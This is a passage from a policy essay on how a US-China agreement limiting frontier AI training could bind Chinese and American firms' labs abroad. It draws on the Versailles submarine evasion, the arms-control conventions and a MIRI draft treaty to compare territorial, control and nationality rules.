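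China could use both rules at once. Officials in Beijing would be very unlikely to let an American company do in China what they had just forbidden Alibaba to do there. The choice between the rules matters more in an agreement, because each government would want to know exactly what the other had promised. If the United States accepted the same limit, the two governments could combine the rules in four ways.

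| China's rule | American rule | Microsoft in Beijing | ByteDance in San Jose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Territorial | Bound by China | Bound by the United States |
| Control | Control | Bound by the United States | Bound by China |
| Territorial | Control | Bound by both | Bound by neither |
| Control | Territorial | Bound by neither | Bound by both |

The third combination is the one to worry about, because the two legal traditions would produce roughly that result if nobody coordinated them. American law has used control rules since the embargo on Cuba. China has complained about American "long-arm jurisdiction" for years, and most of its existing AI rules apply to things that happen in China or leave it. ByteDance could then train a model in California that neither government had promised to prevent, while Microsoft would answer to two sets of inspectors in Beijing.

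If both countries adopted territorial rules, these would cover both laboratories and be the easiest to enforce, since each government would act only within its own territory. But they would miss both companies' researchers in Singapore. Control rules would cover those researchers, but each government would have to rely on the other to discipline a foreign-owned laboratory on its territory. American officials would have to accept that Beijing was responsible for regulating a training run in San Jose.

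### Which rule each government would prefer

A government bargaining hard would want a territorial rule for itself and a control rule for the other side. Beijing would keep ByteDance's and Huawei's groups abroad as a reserve, and Washington would keep the much larger foreign operations of American companies, the most important of which is Google DeepMind in London. Each would notice what the other was doing. China could hardly accept an American promise that left out one of the leading American developers, and Congress would not accept a Chinese promise that ByteDance could avoid by working from an office in California.

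Both governments would therefore probably ask for rules based on both territory and control, with each state limiting everything on its soil and ordering its own companies to obey abroad. Both laboratories would then be bound twice, which does no harm if the limits are identical. China would have to drop some of its objections to long-arm jurisdiction, though it could argue that a control rule written into a treaty has the other state's consent.

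If China alone accepted restraint, a territorial rule would probably suit Washington better, since the San Jose researchers could keep working in America. Few in Congress would defend Microsoft's right to train large models in Beijing. Senator Hawley wrote in January 2024 that Microsoft should shut the laboratory down and that no American company should work with China on AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*. Microsoft would lose little from a Chinese territorial limit, because the Beijing laboratory does not appear to do the training that the limit would forbid.

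### A lopsided mirror

Twenty years ago, American companies had strong laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, while Chinese companies did little advanced research in California. Since then, IBM and Amazon have closed laboratories in China, Microsoft has tried to move hundreds of engineers out and kept its most advanced models from those who stayed, and ByteDance has been hiring for nearly 100 AI jobs in the United States. American companies now do almost no frontier work in China, while Chinese companies do a substantial and perhaps growing amount of work on frontier models in the United States.

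This weakens Beijing's bargaining position over inspections. If each government opened foreign-owned laboratories on its soil to inspection, the Americans would see code and methods that go into ByteDance's flagship models, while the Chinese would see a Microsoft laboratory that publishes most of what it does. Beijing would also have less to threaten in return if Washington closed the San Jose group, since Microsoft has already considered whether to keep the Beijing laboratory. Microsoft's cloud business with Chinese companies might be a better target, but ByteDance needs those services too.

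The imbalance would matter less if an agreement also covered laboratories in third countries. Beijing could ask for limits on American companies' laboratories in London, Zurich and Singapore in exchange for limits on ByteDance's and Huawei's, and the Americans have more to offer there. Microsoft has added to the American presence in third countries by moving researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. They were subject to Chinese law in Beijing, but a limit that stopped at China's border would no longer apply to them.

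## Treaties that reach a state's firms and citizens abroad, from Versailles to draft AI agreements

After the First World War the victors forbade Germany to build submarines, but German shipyards kept designing them in the Netherlands. This is the closest precedent for a Chinese firm that continues frontier research in San Jose or Singapore after Beijing has promised to stop. Later arms treaties used broader wording, some of which appears in draft AI agreements.

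### The German submarine office in The Hague

Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, forbade "the construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes" in Germany. Allied commissions checked compliance inside the country. The article did not mention design or cover anything a German company did abroad.

In July 1922 three German shipbuilders, including Krupp's Germaniawerft yard in Kiel, founded a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding"). The German navy funded it. Hans Techel, who had run U-boat design at Germaniawerft, became technical director. The staff worked from Kiel until 1925, when the company settled some legal difficulties with the Dutch government and eleven people moved to The Hague.

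IvS sold designs, and shipyards in other countries built them. A Rotterdam yard built the first two boats for Turkey, from plans based on a German type of the First World War. A yard in Cádiz finished a larger boat for Spain in 1930, but Spain lost interest and Turkey bought it in 1935. The Soviet navy adapted the same design for its S class. Finnish yards built five more boats. Under the sales contracts, IvS staff, many of them former German naval personnel, helped choose and train the crews and took part in the sea trials, so Germans could learn how the boats behaved without Germany owning any.

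The navy was frank about the purpose in its own records. Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939* lists preparations for a new U-boat arm from 1920, construction in Spain from 1927, a 250-ton "specimen" in Finland, and crew training in both countries. In 1932 the navy opened a U-boat school in Germany and disguised it as an anti-submarine school.

The Finnish boat *Vesikko*, launched in May 1933, was the prototype of the Type II, the small coastal submarine with which Germany resumed production. Britain accepted German submarines in a naval agreement of 18 June 1935. The German navy had already secretly collected parts in Kiel, and it commissioned its first Type II eleven days after the agreement. The Spanish boat led to the Type I, of which Germany built only two. The three largest Finnish boats were prototypes for the Type VII. Germany built about 700 of these, and they did most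 of the fighting in the Atlantic.

Germany would probably have built submarines again without IvS, because it had plenty of engineers with wartime experience. But their last designs would have dated from 1918, and the navy would have had to test new ones after 1935 instead of before.

### Who could have stopped it

Germany was bound by the treaty, but its government did not at first control the evasion. According to Scherff, the navy armed "behind the back" of ministers and parliament until 1927. Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran many of the secret projects, had also put navy money into a film company, and the press found out. After that scandal, the government tacitly approved much of the work and kept it from parliament.

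The German navy seems to have treated the treaty's wording as something to work around. It printed a secret book about its resistance to the treaty, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), and the archive that holds extracts from the book indexes secret U-boat construction in Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy from 1928, told interrogators after the war that it had tried to fulfil the letter of the treaty while still making progress, according to the Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN, a French history website. As a defendant, Raeder had good reason to stress the letter, but his claim is fairly accurate for the design office in The Hague, because Article 191 did not forbid such an office.

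Article 179 came closer. It obliged Germany to stop its citizens from leaving to give military or naval instruction in a foreign country. IvS's help with foreign crews is hard to reconcile with that. But only Germany had a duty to enforce the article, and its navy was paying for the company.

The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and had not signed the treaty, so it had no duty to act. It must have known that the firm was German, since officials had dealt with its legal position and Dutch newspapers reported on the Turkish submarines in June 1927. It is less clear how much the government knew about the German navy's money, but it doesn't seem to have minded much. In the late 1930s IvS helped design battlecruisers for the Dutch navy. Max Gunning, a submarine designer at the Dutch bureau NEVESBU, worked with the firm on a minelayer for Brazil, according to SeaWaves' *Drawing of special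 Schelde submarine resurfaces in Taiwan*. The Dutch got orders for their yards and access to some of the best submarine engineers in Europe, much as Singapore gets a research laboratory from ByteDance.

The Allies could have pressed the Dutch, but their commissions had no authority outside Germany and left even that country in 1927.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

IvS existed to get round the treaty, whereas ByteDance and Huawei opened their groups abroad mainly to hire people, before anyone had asked China to accept a limit. The German navy hated a treaty that foreign governments had imposed, while China would presumably have chosen its restraint. The Chinese government also watches its companies more closely than the German government watched Captain Lohmann.

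In other respects, evasion would be easier with AI. Workers and journalists can see a submarine leave the slipway, and Germany could not bring one home without openly breaking the treaty. A research group abroad can send a finished model home as a file, so the home state would have the forbidden product as well as the skill to make it.

Skill in AI may go out of date faster than skill in submarine design. Techel's team could sell Turkey a submarine based on a wartime design, but an AI training method of the same age would be of little use in 2026. A Singapore group that worked only on small models for nine years would fall far behind anyone who had kept working on large ones, though not behind laboratories that had also stopped.

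IvS could also support itself partly with foreign orders, because navies paid for the submarines from which it learned. A frontier training run is much more expensive, and a group that lost its funding from Beijing would need a new sponsor. If only China were restrained, that sponsor would probably be an American AI company, and the researchers, unlike Techel's team, might never return to work for their home state.

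### From territory to control

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 addresses the Dutch loophole by requiring each member to prohibit and prevent the development (which includes design) and production of biological weapons within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere". If Article 191 had used these words, the German government would have had to stop IvS as soon as it learned of the firm, at least if the navy's money and Krupp's ownership amounted to German control.

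The convention doesn't define control. One reading is that it means places a state runs outside its borders, such as a military base, which would exclude a private company's laboratory abroad. International courts have been strict on the related question of when a state is responsible for what a private group does. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat the contra rebels' acts in general as American acts, although the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels. The court required proof that the United States had effective control over the particular operations. By that standard, China would not control a training run in California just because ByteDance was paying for it, and a state fund's 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing company would make little difference.

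At their review conferences, members of the convention have tried to close the gap with declarations urging each state to extend its laws to acts by its nationals anywhere, where its constitution allows it. These declarations are weaker than the treaty itself, and the convention has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

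The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more precise. Article VII requires each member to do three things:

- prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids, and make it a crime;
- permit no forbidden activity in any place under its control;
- extend its criminal law to forbidden acts that "natural persons" of its nationality commit anywhere.

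The third duty covers only natural persons, meaning human beings, so it leaves out companies. A German engineer who helped make nerve gas in Libya would be committing a crime under German law, but it would be up to Libya to punish a German company's Libyan subsidiary. This fits the rule in *Barcelona Traction* that a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated, and it avoids disputes between members over whose law governs a multinational. The convention partly makes up for the omission by forbidding anyone to assist, encourage or induce a forbidden activity "in any way". A German parent company could therefore still be guilty if it paid for the Libyan plant from Germany.

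A state usually cannot prosecute citizens for crimes committed abroad until they come home. In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who traded through a Swiss company, sold Iraq thousands of tons of chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. He lived in Baghdad for years, beyond the reach of Dutch prosecutors, and returned to the Netherlands after the American invasion of 2003. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The court applied the law of war because the convention did not exist at the time of the sales, but it exercised the kind of jurisdiction over a citizen's conduct abroad that Article VII requires.

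The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines combined the two ideas. Its members must prevent forbidden acts "by persons or on territory under" their jurisdiction or control. A lawyer could argue that the managers of a foreign subsidiary are persons under the control of its home state. Neither China nor the United States has joined that treaty, but both belong to the biological and chemical conventions. Beijing has therefore already accepted clauses on "control anywhere" and on the conduct of its citizens abroad, and would find it hard to object to either in principle.

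### What the draft AI agreements would require

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which some developers were already exceeding in 2025, and would have to report smaller runs above 10^22 and get them approved. They would also ban research that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

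MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement, and no government has adopted it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July and still found no political will for the agreement. The text is useful here mainly because it addresses work that crosses borders.

The draft agreement's basic wording is narrower than that of the Biological Weapons Convention. Each state must stop training and banned research by any entity "within its jurisdiction". The draft's long list of definitions doesn't include jurisdiction, and the articles on training and research don't mention control or citizens abroad. American lawyers would say that a Chinese firm's subsidiary in California is within American jurisdiction. Chinese lawyers could say it is also within China's, since a state may regulate its companies' conduct abroad,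 or could deny this if that suited Beijing better.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with an admission that its authors are not well versed in international law. Its Article VIII restricts more research, including all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, but has the same weakness of tying each state's duty to its jurisdiction.

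Scher and colleagues have a separate paragraph on projects split between jurisdictions. Members must not assist banned research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", or by supplying tools and chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for its own part. This cleverly avoids the argument about corporate nationality, because nobody has to decide which country the project belongs to.

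The paragraph has a drafting flaw, however. It forbids member states to fund or supervise banned research but doesn't expressly require them to stop private companies from doing so. The commentary makes clear that the paragraph is meant to cover companies, but a government looking for a way out would rely on the paragraph alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring members to prohibit their people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, including assisting in banned activities.

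Other drafts focus on computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. Such a cap is easiest to apply where the chips are, so it would depend mostly on the states that host data centres, and much less on those where the researchers or the parent company are based.

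### How a host's performance would be checked

The MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. A government's promise to police the laboratories on its soil would not be enough. A run between the two thresholds could start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, had approved it. At a data centre in Johor, Chinese officials would therefore supervise a Chinese company's work on Malaysian soil, which Malaysia would have accepted by joining.

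Research is harder to monitor than chips. Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This may be feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

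The draft lets a researcher's "home state" oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. If that means the state of citizenship, a Chinese official could sit in on an interview in San Jose while an American asked a Chinese engineer at ByteDance what the company was training. An engineer with parents in Wuhan would be unlikely to say much. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and forbids retaliation against them, but people must first decide to come forward.

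Members could also request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the whole executive council would have to approve the request, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The United States could therefore block an inspection in California, and China could block one at a Malaysian data centre rented by a Chinese firm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

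A duty on the home state would be harder to check. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The MIRI draft raises a similar doubt. Its domestic agency in Beijing would answer to the same leadership as the officials who tell ByteDance what to do, so it would be unlikely to report a group abroad that the leadership wanted to continue.

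### One training run under five wordings

Suppose 60 people in San Jose, 25 of them Chinese citizens, design a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. They work for a Californian subsidiary of a Beijing company. The chips are in a Malaysian data centre, and the money comes from Beijing. The run exceeds the agreed limit. In each case, the limit applies the wording of an existing treaty or draft to frontier AI.

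| Wording | Whom China must stop | Whom the United States and Malaysia must stop, if they join | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles: no building "in" the country | Nobody | Malaysia: the run. The United States: nobody, because design is not building | The design work, wherever it happens |
| Biological Weapons Convention: territory, jurisdiction or "control anywhere" | Nobody, or the whole project, depending on what control means | The United States: the subsidiary and all 60 staff. Malaysia: the data centre | Whatever a government chooses not to find, since nobody inspects |
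| Chemical Weapons Convention: territory, plus citizens anywhere | The parent, for paying, and the 25 citizens | The same as in the row above | Work by the other 35 with new money, if only China has joined |
| MIRI draft: every state answers for its own part | The parent's funding and supervision, as the drafters intended | The United States: the research. Malaysia: the run | Research that needs few chips, and small undeclared clusters |
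| Control rule: whatever a Chinese firm directs | The parent and the subsidiary, and through them the work of all 60 | Nobody, unless they add a territorial rule | Staff who resign, and anything the parent hides |

Under the Versailles wording, China would keep its promise even while its company trained the model. If Malaysia joined the agreement, it would have to stop the run, but the company could move to a data centre in Indonesia within weeks, and the San Jose team would only have to change its login. IvS had the same freedom when it moved between Dutch, Spanish and Finnish yards.

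The Biological Weapons Convention's wording would lead to a long argument. Beijing could say that it did not control a private American company and that Washington was free to close it. Washington could answer that the company took its orders from Beijing. Both would have a reasonable case, and the training run would finish before they settled the matter.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording, China would have a clear duty to stop the payments, and could do so the same day because the parent company is on its territory. It would also have to make the work a crime for the 25 Chinese citizens, 42% of the team. China could prosecute them only if they came home or the United States handed them over, and the two countries have no extradition treaty. The other 35 would break no Chinese law. If the United States had not joined the agreement, they could continue with an American investor's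 money, though with some gaps in the team.

The MIRI draft would be the most likely to lead to the detection of the run, because the chips are hard to hide. The draft assumes that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. This run is 3,000 times larger, so it would take about 3,900 H100s to finish in three months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find a data centre of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about one of 1,000. A cluster of 3,900 is between those sizes, so sales records and help from Malaysian police would matter a good deal. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, it would have no duty to provide either.

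Research without large training runs would be harder to detect. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations would need about 10^24 after three years, which is roughly the draft's limit. The San Jose team could spend those years on small experiments and then train the model. The draft therefore bans such research as well, but only the United States could enforce the ban in San Jose, and it would have to rely more on interviews and tips than on satellite photographs.

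A control rule would bind the whole team through one company, whatever its members' citizenship, but it would need a definition of control. The US Treasury's test, more than half the votes, would not work for ByteDance because its Beijing company does not own its San Jose one. A better test would be based on who approves the budget and gives the instructions. This is closer to how the company works, but a foreign government would have to see internal documents to apply it.

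A treaty would have the widest coverage if it combined territorial and control rules with the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance. It would still miss researchers who resign and start again elsewhere, though a nationality clause would reach some of them.

### Objections to a control rule

The oldest objection to a control rule concerns sovereignty, because the rule lets Beijing decide what people may do in California. Host states resented such rules when Washington made them, as in the *Sensor* case.

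A treaty partly resolves the conflict with a host state's authority, since a host that signs it has agreed to the rule. Even if the host had not signed, a Chinese rule that only told the Beijing parent to stop funding the subsidiary would intrude very little on that authority. Beijing would have a weaker case for binding the subsidiary's American directors personally.

Collecting information is a harder problem. To show that it was keeping its promise, China would have to know what the San Jose group was doing, which would give it a treaty reason to collect data on code, chips and staff in California. American officials would suspect espionage, sometimes correctly. China's reports could go to the host government first, or contain only totals of computing power. But a total would not reveal research that makes small training runs more powerful.

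Companies may also face conflicting duties. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves because the American embargo covers foreign companies that Americans control. Canadian law forbade companies to comply with the embargo, and the Canadian government began an inquiry. The subsidiary put the pyjamas back on sale, which exposed its parent to possible action by the US Treasury.

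A limit on AI would cause fewer conflicts of this kind than an embargo, because almost no law requires a company to train a large model. A company that stops training breaks no rule in California, Malaysia or Germany, though it may owe money to its landlord, its data centre and its staff. Conflicts over reporting are much more likely, because both American data rules and Chinese secrecy law can keep records from crossing the border. If the agreement did not settle such a conflict, it would be sensible for the host's law to govern the records and the stricter limit to govern the training.

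The last objection is that Chinese staff would suffer. If 25 people in a team of 60 risked prison in their own country for work that was legal for their colleagues, a manager would be tempted to keep them off sensitive work or to avoid hiring more Chinese staff. American experience with security rules suggests that this would happen. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had cited export controls to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens. A year earlier, the department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

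American law would only partly protect the staff. It bars employers from discriminating by national origin, but in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination. An employer who turned away Chinese citizens because Chinese law would punish them might have a defence.

This is a strong objection to a nationality rule but a weaker one to a control rule, which stops the project for everyone working on it, American or Chinese. Penalties could fall on the parent company and the executives who gave the orders. If the drafters also wanted a nationality clause, they could limit it to people who knowingly continued a forbidden project after its closure, and apply the same clause to Americans working in China.

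Beijing could still pressure Chinese engineers through their families. An agreement could forbid this and let the host country give asylum to engineers who are pressured, as the MIRI draft does for whistleblowers. But outsiders could hardly verify that the pressure had stopped, and many engineers would probably leave the Chinese firm before the limit took effect.
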